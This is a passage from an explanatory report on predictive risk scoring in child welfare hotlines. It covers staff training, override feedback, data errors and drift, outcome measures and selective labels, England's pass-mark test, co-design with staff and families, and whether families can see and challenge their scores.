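Real outcomes arrive slowly, so new staff could also practise on past cases. *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised online experiment. Most training for decision tools checks each answer against a correct one, but child welfare cases seldom have a correct answer that matches both what the model predicts and what the worker is trying to achieve. The researchers therefore aimed to teach "critical use", or weighing a prediction against information the worker has and the model lacks.

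The participants were novices who practised screening decisions with a tool's predictions, faster than real work allows and with no family at stake. They came to disagree with the tool in patterns resembling those of experienced workers. They explained that they used the written accounts of the cases, which the model did not have, to decide when to rely on it.

People without screening experience may rely heavily on a score. In the Larimer study, 12 data and social scientists with no such experience reported relying on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46% of reviews, compared with 16% for screeners. One of the scientists used the score to justify screening out a case without looking at the factors in detail.

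But resembling experienced workers is a limited goal, because they make mistakes too. A novice who learns to disagree with the tool as they do may also pick up their biases. The experiment took place online, so it doesn't show whether the effect would last through months of real referrals. An agency could test this by giving half of its new screeners the practice sessions and comparing their decisions and written reasons with those of the other half.

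### What designers can learn from overrides

The team's note about the siblings contains a possible data error and some context, and these should go to different people. The table shows one way to sort what workers report.

| Worker's report | Who responds | What happens to the score |
|---|---|---|
| A record belongs to someone else | Data staff, within days | Recalculated if the report is right; both versions stay on file |
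| A record is accurate but matters less in this case | The team | Unchanged, with the note beside it |
| The model lacks something that staff often need | Designers, at the next revision | Unchanged until then |
| The allegation does not meet the legal test | Managers, if a default keeps causing this conflict | Unchanged |

Reasons for overriding a score are useful data, but designers can misread them. Suppose staff override 200 high scores in a year and in 90 cases write that an investigator visited recently. Designers might add recent investigations to the model. That could raise these families' scores further, because families with a recent investigation may be more likely to have a child removed. Staff meant that another visit would do little good, not that the danger was low. A better response would be to show the date and result of the last investigation prominently.

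Override reasons also come only from cases in which someone disagreed. If staff accept a bad score, they give no reason, and designers never hear about it. Asking staff for a sentence of explanation in a small random sample of agreements would help fill this gap. Designers should be even more careful about training the model to copy every override as if it were correct, because the model would learn the staff's mistakes along with their knowledge.

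Workers should also get a reply when they report a wrong record. A screener who has reported several and heard nothing has little reason to keep reporting them.

### Catching faults and drift

Data staff check the siblings' disputed record and find that the software had matched two men by name and year of birth. The foster care record had added 0.7 to the model's sum. Without it, the sum falls from −1.8 to −2.5, and the predicted chance of removal falls from 14% to about 8%. The score falls from 15 to 12, but the original 15 stays in the file because the team saw that score when it decided.

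The error may matter more for the other man's family, because if the software attached his record to the wrong father, his own children's score may be too low. Data staff therefore search for every match of this kind and find 60 affected families. A supervisor reviews the referrals that teams screened out with an understated score, starting with the largest errors.

The Allegheny software fault suggests that an agency can't rely on workers to notice such errors, so it needs regular checks. Suppose 200 families are referred each week, 30% of whom normally have no earlier referrals, and a fault starts to wipe the history of 5% of all families. The number of families with no recorded history would rise from about 60 to 70 a week, within the usual variation of about 13 either way. Over 13 weeks, it would rise from 780 to 910, well outside the usual variation of about 46.

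Comparing the tool's inputs with the original files would reveal errors faster. If the inputs are wrong for 5% of families and someone checks ten random files a week, the chance of finding at least one error is 40% in the first week and 87% within four weeks. Software could compare simple counts, such as the number of earlier referrals, for every family every night.

A model can also become less accurate even when its data are correct, because families, reporting habits and agency policy change. This is called drift. Suppose 500 children had a score of 15 two years ago. At a rate of 14%, about 70 should have entered foster care since then. If only 50 did, the shortfall of 20 is more than twice the usual chance variation of about eight. The true variation is somewhat larger, though, because siblings often enter care together.

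If the model still ranks children well, the agency can correct its percentages without rebuilding it. Lowering the constant b₀ by about 0.4 would bring a 14% prediction down to 10%. It would lower every other prediction too, so the agency should first check that predictions are too high across the whole scale. If the ranking has got worse, the model needs new weights.

An agency could track removals within three months and the number of disputed records so that it doesn't have to wait two years for a warning. If removals fell, it would still have to work out why. Staff might have used high scores to get help to families sooner. If that help worked, fewer of those children would enter foster care, and the model would look less accurate because it had helped prevent the removals it predicted.

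### Who does the extra work?

If each member of a five-person team spends two extra minutes on feedback for each of 10,000 referrals a year, the total is about 1,670 hours, or most of a full-time job. Teams could save much of that time by writing notes only on referrals where a record looks wrong or the score is far from their own view, and on a small random sample of the rest.

Caseworkers may already be doing some of the work unofficially. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), a two-year ethnography of a child welfare agency, describes "repair work", in which caseworkers had to fix decisions and procedures disrupted by faulty tools, on top of their ordinary duties. One simple tool, built around caseworkers' own decision-making, led to better outcomes, but the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly.

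An agency that can't do everything should probably start with the data checks. They take screening teams almost no time, and they can find a wrong record in a family's file even when nobody on the team has reason to doubt the score.

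## How should decision quality be measured, and who should choose the measures?

Data checks can show that a family's record is correct, but an agency with perfect records could still make bad decisions. To find out, the agency has to define a good decision and measure its decisions against that definition. The table compares eight measures. The last column shows what staff would probably do more of if managers judged them by each measure alone.

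| Yardstick | What it captures | What it misses | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Danger serious enough for the agency and a court to act | Harm to children who stay at home; removals that were unnecessary | Picking families the agency tends to separate |
| Later referral | New concern from someone outside the agency | Harm nobody reports; malicious or repeated calls | Picking families whom teachers and police see often |
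| Confirmed maltreatment | Abuse or neglect that an investigator found evidence of | Families nobody visited | Picking cases that are easy to prove |
| Hospital visits | Physical harm, recorded outside the agency | Hunger, fear and neglect that never reach a hospital | Preventing injuries ahead of other harm |
| Consistency between workers | Whether a family's treatment depends on who takes the call | Mistakes that everyone makes | Following habit, or the score |
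| Burden on families | The number of investigations and the distress they cause | Children left in danger | Doing less |
| Lawfulness | Whether the allegation met the legal test | Whether the decision helped anyone | Caution and careful paperwork |
| Soundness of reasoning | Whether staff made good use of what they knew | Reasons they did not write down | Good writing as well as good thinking |

Removal is a difficult measure to use because it can count as a success or a failure. A screening team gets credit when the agency later removes a child whom the team screened in, but an agency that supports families well hopes to remove fewer children.

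Figures on confirmed maltreatment are easy to misread. Grimon and Mills calculate from California investigations between 2014 and 2019 that most first-time confirmed victims had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. This doesn't show what share of screening decisions were wrong, because the calculation leaves out the screened-out children who did not become confirmed victims, and there may be far more of them.

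Grimon and Mills combined hospital records into their harm index. These records cover every child, whether or not anyone investigated, and they don't depend on children's memories of maltreatment, which are often poor or selective.

The first four measures all count bad events, and research on these tools also focuses on them. In the 50 publications that Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020) reviewed, 28 models predicted a future maltreatment event, while only five studies looked at what makes a foster placement succeed. In the invented case of the two siblings, the agency helped most by arranging evening childcare, which none of the four measures would record.

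Outcomes are more useful for judging many decisions together than for judging one. If a team screens out 100 children who each have a 5% chance of later removal, about five will later be removed even if every decision was reasonable. To judge a particular decision, a reviewer has to read the file to see whether the team understood the allegation, checked the history and considered what a visit would change.

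### The same decisions by different measures

Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 referrals, each about one child, and screens in 300. Two years later, the agency looks up three outcomes for all the children.

| Outcome within two years | All children | Screened in | Screened out | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 60 | 54 | 6 | 18% | 90% | 26% |
| New referral | 250 | 75 | 175 | 25% | 30% | 30% |
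| Hospital visit linked to maltreatment | 40 | 16 | 24 | 5% | 40% | 30% |

Precision is the share of screened-in children who had the outcome, which for removal is 54 out of 300. Recall is the share of children with the outcome whom the team screened in, or 54 out of 60. The false positive rate is the share of children without the outcome whom the team screened in, or 246 out of 940.

The team looks excellent if the measure is removal, because it picked out nine in ten of the children who later entered foster care. But it identified only about 30% of the children with new referrals, no better than choosing 300 children at random. It did slightly better than chance at identifying children with hospital visits, but still missed most of them.

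The other measures add to the confusion. A second team rereads the files and makes the same decision on 800 of the 1,000. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two teams that each screened in a random 30% would agree on about 580. A lawyer finds that 50 decisions did not follow the legal test, so 95% were lawful. A parents' group points out that 246 children went through an investigation and then stayed at home.

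Some of those 246 may be the team's best decisions. Suppose that in 30 of them, children are safe only because the investigator arranged help. All 30 count as false positives in the removal row, so more effective help lowers the team's measured precision.

### When the agency creates the outcome

The 90% recall for removal is also partly an artefact of which families the agency investigated. Agencies rarely remove a child without investigating first, and this one did not investigate the 700 families it screened out. If ten of those children were in as much danger as the ones it removed, the records would show this only if someone called again. This is the selective labels problem, in which some outcomes exist only for the families on whom the agency chose to act.

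A model trained on such records can help confirm its own predictions. Suppose 200 families face the same danger, but 100 of them have a long record with the agency. Staff investigate 60 of the families with long records and 20 of the others, and one investigation in ten ends in removal. The data then contain six removals from the first group and two from the second. A model learns that a long record triples the risk, so it gives those families higher scores. If staff then investigate 90 of those families and ten of the others, the next round of data will contain nine removals from the first group and one from the second. The model now appears more accurate, although the danger was the same in both groups.

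In reality, the danger does differ. Higher scores in Colorado were associated with more hospital visits as well as more removals, so this kind of loop probably exaggerates a real difference there rather than creating one. Removal data alone aren't enough to measure how much it exaggerates the difference.

Oregon DHS (2019) stated explicitly that its screening tool predicted whether a report would lead to removal if staff assigned it for investigation. The predicted outcome therefore depended on the agency's own actions, and the agency could check the prediction only for reports it investigated.

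Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, treat selective labels as one of five ways in which a recorded outcome can mislead. They call such an outcome a proxy, because it stands in for something nobody can observe directly, such as whether a child is safe. The other four are:

- **Measurement error.** The record differs systematically from what staff care about, as when a child enters foster care for reasons other than abuse.
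- **Intervention effects.** The decision changes the outcome, as when help prevents a removal.
- **Selection bias.** Past decisions brought some groups to the agency's attention more than others, so the data describe some groups better than others.
- **Confounding.** Something missing from the data, such as what the caller said, influenced both the decision and the outcome.

Intervention effects can make a model most misleading about the children whom an investigation would help most. Suppose 100 similar children each have a 40% chance of serious harm without an investigation and a 10% chance with one, and the agency investigates 90 of them. Nine of those 90 children and four of the other ten come to harm, so the records show a rate of 13%. A model trained on these records gives the next such child a fairly low score, and a team that trusts the score may screen the child out, leaving the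 child with a 40% chance of serious harm. Guerdan and colleagues cite work by Coston and colleagues that demonstrated this kind of underestimate.

Confounding is harder to deal with. Staff may decide better than the model because they heard the call, but if they used what they heard to choose whom to investigate, the children they screened out differ from the others in ways that no record shows. Statistical adjustment cannot fully correct for those differences.

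### Checking a proxy

An agency can't test a proxy against the truth, but it can look for signs that the proxy is flawed, for example by training a model on one outcome and seeing how well it predicts others. Guerdan and colleagues list several outcomes that child welfare agencies may track, including confirmed allegations, acceptance for services, new referrals, foster care and hospital stays. Good results across all of them would be encouraging, but less so if the agency's own decisions produced most of the outcomes. Confirmed maltreatment, services and foster care all usually require a visit from an investigator, so hospital or school records are a better check.

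Comparing screeners is another way to learn about families who were screened out. If calls reach screeners at random, lenient and strict screeners will receive similar cases. The strict screeners' extra investigations then show what might have been happening in the families that lenient screeners screened out. In Allegheny, however, supervisors sometimes gave the more complex referrals to experienced staff, which would spoil the comparison.

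An agency can check a proxy without any data by using the "Oracle Test", which Chouldechova and colleagues proposed. People imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry them. With a perfect model of removal, a screening team would know exactly which children the agency was going to take into care, but not which of those removals were justified, which children would suffer unnoticed at home, or where a visit would help. Better predictions can't solve these problems, so if these problems matter most, the agency should work on the choice of outcome before it spends money on accuracy.

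Guerdan and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments on how people make decisions with the help of a model and found that only a small fraction examined problems with the outcome itself.

### Why agreement with the score won't do

Judging workers by how often they agree with the tool's score would reward them for repeating the tool's mistakes. The measure would also have every flaw of the outcome that the model predicts. Managers may be tempted to use it because outcomes take years to arrive.

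Disagreement between staff and the score is still a good reason to review a case. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that Douglas County had screened out many children with the highest scores. Those cases are worth reviewing, but they can't be assumed to be errors. Each year, an agency could take a sample of them, along with some low-scoring cases that staff screened in, and ask reviewers who can't see the score whether the decision was sound. If reviewers mostly agree with staff, staff judgement is adding something to the score. If they mostly agree with the score, staff may need training or may be giving weight to a detail that doesn't matter.

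### England sets a pass mark

What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre in England, set the score a model would need to count as a success before starting its analysis. Most developers train a model first and then describe how well it did. The centre worked with four local authorities, the councils that run children's services in England, to build models for eight outcomes, such as whether a child would need a formal protection plan within a year of an assessment. In September 2020, it reported that none of the models had reached the required score.

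The measure was average precision, and the pass mark was 0.65. Researchers rank the children from highest to lowest predicted risk and move down the list. Each time they reach a child who had the outcome, they record the precision, which is the share of children up to that point who had the outcome. They then average these figures. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that guesses at random scores roughly the share of all the children who have the outcome. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) gives that share as between 2% and 7% for seven of the eight outcomes.

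Ten of the 24 models did have an AUC above 0.65. The researchers called this an "easy win", because it mostly reflected how well the models recognised children who were not at risk. The rates in Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* show why that is easy. On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six in ten of their warnings were wrong. Applied to 1,000 children, 50 of whom have the outcome, these rates would produce the following result:

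| | Child has the outcome | Child does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives a warning | 10 | 15 |
| Model gives no warning | 40 | 935 |

The model has a false positive rate below 2% and classifies 94.5% of the children correctly, but a model that never gave a warning would classify 95% correctly.

Fixing the pass mark in advance stopped the researchers from picking whichever measure made the models look best. But 0.65 was still a judgement. The centre said it was lower than it would recommend for a model in real use, yet it is a demanding standard for a rare outcome. The Los Angeles model would probably fail too, because its precision is already down to 57% when it has identified only two in five of the children who enter foster care, and would fall further as more children were flagged to identify the rest.

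The test also covered only prediction: no social worker used the models, so the test can't show whether staff would have made better decisions with them. In Colorado, an imperfect score seems to have helped staff who knew its limits. The English result is a good reason not to act on such a model's warnings alone, but it is weaker evidence that no model could help.

What Works also tried adding text from social workers' reports, which improved some models and made others worse. Michael Sanders, who led the centre, suggested that staff turnover and changes in practice may make text a less stable predictor.

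Sanders said that anyone who believed such tools worked should now publish how well they performed. The government said it still expected more councils to adopt the technology. One council, Hackney in London, had already dropped a commercial tool in late 2019 because it did not bring the expected benefits. But the University of Bristol's *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children's social care* reports that many authorities have turned to data linkage and predictive models of risk at a time of smaller workforces, tight budgets and critical reviews of child deaths.

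The Department for Education's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024) tells councils to set their criteria for success before they evaluate a tool, to measure how well their existing process works for comparison, and to develop the tool further if it falls short. But the department describes the guidance as non-statutory, so councils can ignore it.

Reporting on predictive tools has not improved much. *Beware the algorithm* (Burke, Knowles and Ashworth, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of predictive analytics in children's social care. The studies gave little information about error rates for most of the models and rarely examined how false positives affect families. The Department for Education's call for evidence, *AI and Technology in Children's Social Care* (2026), which closed on 1 May, asked councils how they evaluate their tools.

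### Asking staff and families

Deciding whether to accept 15 wrong warnings in order to find ten children means judging how many unnecessary investigations are worth one prevented injury. Data scientists can say what a threshold will do, but they have no special knowledge that helps with that judgement. This is the main argument for co-design, in which staff, families or both help decide what a tool does and how to judge it. An ethics review from What Works, published some months before the test, recommended that people likely to be affected by a system take part in developing it, with their consent. It also suggested looking for positive measures as well as negative ones, as Community Care reported.

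The English guidance's list of people to invite includes children and families, young people who have left care, community groups, frontline social workers, managers, and safeguarding staff in schools and hospitals. The guidance suggests surveys for simple questions, focus groups for difficult or high-risk ones, and private conversations for people who are uncomfortable in groups. It also provides questions for each stage. Before choosing a solution, a council might ask what could help other than data. At the design stage, it might ask which outcomes people want and which they would not accept.

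The information participants are shown affects how useful their input can be. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed four parents and eight social work students, five of whom had social work experience, for *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*. Each participant spent about 90 minutes on a video call with a researcher, exploring synthetic cases modelled on Allegheny's data. Participants compared pairs of children, first without and then with the algorithm's prediction, and looked at charts of how the algorithm treated different groups.

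The researchers asked about three ideas of fairness, each applied to five characteristics, such as the child's age and the family's race:

| A fair algorithm should... | Share of answers in favour |
|---|---|
| make errors of each kind at the same rate in every group ("equalized odds") | 67% |
| rate the same share of every group as high-risk ("statistical parity") | 43% |
| ignore the characteristic ("unawareness") | 42% |

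Participants could support more than one standard, but an algorithm often can't meet all of them. Suppose that 20 in every 100 children in one group are truly at high risk, and 10 in every 100 in another. A tool with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups meets the first standard. It fails the second because it will flag 28 in every 100 children in the first group (12 correctly and 16 by mistake) and 24 in every 100 in the second (6 correctly and 18 by mistake).

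The 67% figure also hides some disagreement. Several supporters of equal error rates did not want to make the tool less accurate for one group to match another, although that may be the only way to equalise the rates. People also understood the questions differently. Some took them to be about whether equal rates would be enough for fairness, some whether fairness required them, and others whether anyone should force the rates to match.

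All 12 participants agreed on only one of 14 pairs of cases, in which one allegation was clearly more serious. When two children differed only in age, six participants put the younger child first and five would have treated them the same.

The study had only 12 participants, so its percentages are weak evidence about the wider public. The researchers recruited the parents through their own social media accounts and parent groups, and the paper does not report that any of the parents had been investigated. The charts also showed which children were "truly" at high risk, information that no agency has. An agency would have to calculate error rates from a proxy such as removals, and a biased tool could then pass a fairness test because the proxy shares its bias.

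### Settling disagreements

If 12 people can't agree on whether a younger child should come first, an agency needs a way to settle such conflicts without consensus. It could weight each measure and add up the results, but a single total would hide the trade-offs that people disagree about. It may be better to put particular choices to a panel of staff and families, who may have a clear view on them even if they can't say what recall they want. In the example of 1,000 referrals, the agency could tell the panel that screening in 100 more children would probably reach eight of the 24 who later had a hospital visit, and would put the families of the other 92 through an investigation.

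The panel can't vote to waive the legal test for an investigation or to approve a tool that discriminates unlawfully. It could set minimum standards, such as limits on unnecessary investigations and on the gap between groups, and let the agency choose among the tools that meet them all. If members still disagree, publishing the minority's reasons would be more honest than publishing an average of everyone's views.

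The rules for changing the measures matter as much as the first choice of measures. An agency that sees poor results on hospital visits will be tempted to judge itself by removals instead. It can avoid this by publishing dated measures before the tool goes live, applying any change only to future results, and requiring that both it and the panel agree to the change. Developers should explain what is technically possible, but they should not vote on the standard their own product must meet. No child welfare agency seems to have tested such an arrangement, so these are suggestions.

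### Consultation without power

Brown and colleagues (2019) held workshops on predictive tools with families, child welfare workers and service providers while working with an agency that was developing a model. According to Saxena and colleagues' review, participants were uncomfortable with such tools. They thought the tools concentrated on families' failings, doubted that the data were unbiased, and worried about the effect on workers' decisions. Cheng and colleagues give a more favourable summary of research on affected communities. They report that families and workers expected considerable benefit from some proposed uses, provided that a person stayed involved. Both accounts may be right, since people can welcome one use of a tool and dislike the idea behind it.

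Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, object that Brown and colleagues asked about particular design choices but not whether the agency should have a model at all. More generally, the objection is that consulting people without giving them power over a decision makes it look legitimate after someone else has made it. For example, if parents choose only the colour of a warning, the agency can still say that it designed the tool with parents.

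Stapleton and colleagues asked the wider question independently of any agency. They ran seven online workshops with 35 people. Fourteen were parents with experience of the system, 20 had worked or trained in child social work, and some were both. Two workshops were for parents only, so that no parent there had to speak in front of people with power over families. After a ten-minute explanation of predictive models, participants discussed what an ideal system would achieve, then wrote down ideas for changing the tools or the system. Each group made a shared list but did not have to agree on it.

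Most participants opposed current predictive models, which they thought made existing problems worse. They proposed using data to evaluate the agency and its staff, to advise mandated reporters when *not* to make a report, and to direct resources to families before anyone was harmed. They also suggested changes that need little or no technology. The first proposal would require measuring the agency's conduct, and the measures used for ranking families would be of little use for that.

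The workshops show that a narrower consultation can miss serious opposition, but they do not show how common that opposition is. Thirteen participants came through an organisation for affected parents, which may attract people with the worst experiences. The group included few people who had been in foster care or adopted, and nobody under 18. Children whom an agency failed to protect might not want the same measures as parents whom it investigated without cause.

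Defenders of consultation reasonably reply that limited influence is better than none. Allegheny added types of allegation to its tool because staff asked for them. A public agency also answers to the law and to elected officials, so it can't hand over its decisions to workshop participants. The English guidance follows this reasoning. It says that co-design should go beyond consulting people and empower them, but that an outside ethics committee should be "an advisory, not a decision-making body", with the project team responsible for the result. It does at least advise councils to tell participants from the start how much influence they will have.

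This reply works for the details of a tool that people broadly accept, but it is much weaker when they object to the tool itself. In the What Works poll of 129 English social workers, only 26% supported the most popular use of predictive analytics, finding families who might need early help, and 34% thought nobody should use predictive analytics at all. Asking this second group about screen layouts would not have answered their objection. In St Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised, uninvited, against an algorithm meant to predict which children would get involved with the juvenile justice system, and blocked it.

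Yoo, Watkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building and Governing AI Systems* that social workers should hold design and governance roles themselves. In their account of a typical technology team, data scientists usually choose the measure of success, the outcome that a model predicts and the threshold at which it acts. Product managers decide which problem the team works on next, and designers set the defaults that a hurried caseworker is unlikely to change. Practitioners seldom hold any of these positions. Yoo and colleagues cite a review of 24 digital mental health tools, which found that clinicians had some involvement in 17 but end users were not decision-makers in any.

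England's health service requires both the maker of a health IT system and the organisation that uses it to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a senior clinician with a current professional registration who is accountable for the system's safety documents. A child welfare agency could give an experienced caseworker a similar post, with the authority to delay a launch if the tool missed its pass mark.

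Yoo and colleagues offer no evidence that tools improve when social workers hold these roles, and they acknowledge that a product manager's authority varies a lot between organisations. Employers can also cut ethics posts, as several technology companies did in 2022 and 2023. In a small county that buys its software, a well-placed employee may change little, because the vendor weighs the county's requests against those of all its other customers.

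Social workers also cannot substitute for families. A caseworker on the design team will know why a missed visit might mean little, but she also works for the agency that investigates parents and may share its view of how much investigation is reasonable. A fair division might give staff the main say over whether a tool fits their work, and give families a binding say over how the agency may use it on them, including the right to refuse it before the agency signs a contract.

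## What can families see and challenge?

In the invented case of the two siblings, data staff found that part of the score came from another man's foster care record. The children's mother could probably have spotted the mistake at once if anyone had shown her the record. The investigator had to tell her what the allegations were, but under the rules in Allegheny County or New York City, nobody would have told her about the score.

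### What two agencies disclose

Allegheny County publishes a lot about its tool, including its methods, data sources and evaluations, but tells families nothing about their own scores. According to the Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), only call screeners and their supervisors can see the scores, not investigators or the courts. Ho and Burke (2023), in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination*, report that families and their lawyers aren't allowed to know the scores either. In 2019 the county was considering changing this policy. In 2024 the department called transparency the most important principle in introducing any technology, but still kept scores from everyone who handles a case after the hotline.

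New York's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) has to list its algorithms in a yearly public report. NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) describes six ACS tools, two more than the year before. The oldest ranks open investigations by the predicted chance that ACS will substantiate physical or sexual abuse within the next two years. ACS uses this ranking to choose about 3,000 of its 50,000 investigations for review each year. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reports that ACS doesn't tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the tool flags a case.

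Allegheny treats parents differently when it uses a model to offer help. Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) describes a voluntary support programme for parents of newborns, which uses a separate risk model to find the families with the greatest need. In a leaflet for parents, Allegheny County DHS (2020) answers the question "How did I get put on that list?" by explaining that it matched birth records with its records of services.

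| | Allegheny hotline | Allegheny's Hello Baby | New York case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model helps decide | Whether to investigate | Whom to offer support | Which investigations to review |
| What the public can read | Methods, data sources, evaluations | Questions and answers | A yearly summary |
| What the family learns | Nothing about its score | How the model led to the offer | Nothing |

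The county can explain a model in plain language. It has a stronger reason to do so for Hello Baby, because parents have to agree to take part, whereas an investigation goes ahead without their consent.

New York's yearly summary also leaves out details that parents might want to dispute. The Markup obtained an internal audit showing that the model used 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age and the caregivers' mental health. ACS retrained the model in 2025 on investigations from 2012 to 2022, so that list describes an earlier version. The city's 2026 report says the current model uses only ACS records, but it doesn't list the variables. Those records presumably include addresses, so parents can't tell whether the model still uses their neighbourhood.

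### Disputing a record, a decision or a score

Parents have several ways to challenge what an agency does, but none of them is designed for a score.

| What the parent disputes | Usual route | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| A finding of abuse or neglect | Appeal against the finding | May change if the record changes |
| A child's removal | Court hearing | None |
| A wrong record | Request to whoever keeps the record | Changes if the correction reaches the model |
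| The score itself | None that either agency describes | None |
| Discrimination | Civil rights complaint or lawsuit | May lead to changes for later families |

Agencies reply that a high score doesn't establish that a parent has done anything wrong, and that a judge decides whether to remove a child after hearing from lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. This is a good answer for families who reach court. But under the first version of Allegheny's tool, only about 9% of the screened-in referrals it covered led to a removal within 90 days. For most of the other families, the main intrusion was the investigation itself, which a later appeal could not undo.

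Correcting the data is also difficult. A critical audit of the Allegheny tool found "no mechanism to amend past data," according to a summary by the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups behind the audit. The county did add a way for staff to report scores that seem wrong. In an early survey, nearly three quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw such a score, and another 11% said they often did.

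Giving parents a similar option would catch some errors that staff miss, but parents have little reason to report a mistake that lowers the score. Scores can be too low as well as too high, as they were during the Allegheny software fault, so an agency would still need its own data checks.

Access also raises a privacy problem, because the score draws on records about everyone in the household. A mother who sees all the inputs might learn about her partner's psychiatric treatment, and a violent former partner might learn about hers. An agency could show each adult only their own records and state plainly that other people's records also affected the score.

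### Should a court see the score?

Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, told The Markup that nothing her office receives from ACS in court cases even suggests the agency used such a tool. Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, said lawyers and courts had been discouraged from asking about the Allegheny score.

*Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making* (Trail, 2024) argues that a score that prompted an investigation is evidence like any other, and that a parent's lawyer has a duty to request it. An agency could reply that the score is irrelevant to a removal, since the investigator never saw it and the judge has to decide whether the child is in danger now.

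Trail also tested what might happen if courts did see scores. About 250 lawyers, judges and law students read two accounts based on real Texas cases and rated how likely they would be, as the judge, to order various outcomes. They then saw a randomly chosen low, medium or high score and answered again. After allowing for their first answers, those who saw a high score rated their likelihood of taking the first child into state custody about 0.6 points higher on a six-point scale than those who saw a low score, and about 0.8 points higher for the second child. A medium score had roughly half as much effect, and people's confidence in their answers hardly changed.

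The experiment probably overstates the effect of a real score. Participants were told the model was 90% accurate, which is better than any of the real tools Trail discusses, and were explicitly asked to take the score into account in the second set of questions. Only ten participants were judges. The study had no control group that answered twice without seeing a score, so it can't show whether medium scores alarmed people or low ones reassured them.

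Even so, the result is a problem for Trail's argument, because it supports the county's main reason for keeping scores out of court. One compromise, which no agency seems to have tried, would be to give the score and its inputs to the parent's lawyer, but not to the judge unless one side could show that the score had affected the case. The lawyer could then look for errors in the records without the score influencing the decision on removal.

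### Poverty in the records

In 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) published *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the Allegheny tool. The audit treats a tool's design choices as policy decisions, and one of its main objections concerns which families have records for the model to use. Allegheny's data system links 21 sources, including publicly funded mental health care, addiction treatment and jail bookings. A mother who sees a therapist through a public programme will appear in these data, but one who pays for a private therapist may not.

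Whether a referral gets a score depends on the county's records. In April 2017, about 10% of referrals got no score because the county had only basic details, such as age and address, for everyone involved. While the first version was in use, staff investigated 23% of referrals without a score, compared with 31% of those with low scores and 41% overall. The families without scores may have been safer, or the county may have known less about them, but the figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

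The county replies that using a service doesn't automatically raise a score, because the effect depends on who used it, how recently and for how long. The county later dropped benefits data altogether. It also points out that children with high scores had more hospital visits for injuries. For example, 0.65% of children with a score of 20 had a hospital visit for self-harm or attempted suicide, compared with 0.03% of those with a score of 1. This is useful evidence that the score reflects more than poverty, although self-harm is a weak test because the model already used mental health records.

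In New York, some inputs make it hard to tell poverty from neglect. Defector, which is strongly critical of ACS, reports that the earlier model included "financial resource management" and whether a parent was "unable/unwilling" to provide food, clothing, shelter or medical care. A parent who can't afford food needs different help from one who refuses to provide it, so recording the two separately would be an improvement.

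### Disability and the Justice Department

The objection about disability concerns the use of county mental health and other behavioural health services, which the ACLU's researchers found could add up to three points to a child's score, according to ABC 17 News. That can raise a score from 15 to 18, enough to trigger the county's high-risk default in most homes.

Ho and Burke reported in January 2023 that the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers had been examining the Allegheny tool for possible discrimination against families with disabilities. Several people had filed complaints the previous autumn. Frank filed one for a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. The department declined to comment, and the county said it had not heard from the department.

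*The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy investigation hostile to these tools, found no public findings from the inquiry as of July 2026, and none seem to have appeared since. Neither the inquiry nor the lack of findings shows whether the county or the tool broke the law.

Allegheny defended using the disability data, saying that they help predict removal and that parents with disabilities may need more support. It has also removed some of these data in updates. Traci LaLiberte, who studies disability and child welfare at the University of Minnesota, objects that such data measure what people can't change instead of how they behave.

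Disability's power to predict removal is a weak defence if agencies remove children partly because of prejudice. In a separate case that did not involve a score, the Justice Department (2024) found that Arizona's child welfare agency discriminated against parents with disabilities, and that its concerns about one mother rested on "stereotypes and speculation" instead of anything specific she had done. A model trained on decisions like that would associate disability with higher risk. The Arizona finding also shows that parents can successfully complain about human decisions, but complaining about a score is harder because they first have to find out that it exists.

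### When an old report counts against a family

Allegheny's model counts earlier allegations even if investigators did not confirm them, because the county found that they help predict what happens next. These allegations may be predictive because the family was in real trouble that nobody could prove, or because the same angry relative keeps calling.

*Mother sues NYC, saying ACS harassed her family with false abuse reports* (Max, 2026) describes more than a year of visits to Katie Valdez's family by caseworkers from New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS). The caseworkers, who sometimes came in the middle of the night, questioned her children and searched their bodies for signs of abuse. Valdez's former partner pleaded guilty in 2025 to making false reports. Valdez is suing the city and says ACS knew the reports were false. ACS says state law requires it to look into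 every report, even those that may be fake.

Her lawsuit is about the agency's conduct, and nothing in Max's account suggests that a score played a part. But New York's model uses past investigations, so a series of false reports could push a family up the ranking. An agency could reduce this problem by excluding reports that a court or investigator has found malicious, though most false reports will never be proved false.

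Expiry dates on records also help. In Pennsylvania, an unfounded report can leave the records after one year and 120 days, and the model then loses access to it. Founded reports stay much longer. According to Trail's summary of the audit, criminal history counted no matter how old it was. HRDAG (2023) quotes the audit team's conclusion that some inputs cast "permanent suspicion" on families and "offer no means of recourse". That conclusion is too strong for unfounded reports that expire, but it seems fair for an old conviction that the model never stops counting.

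### What the agencies say in reply

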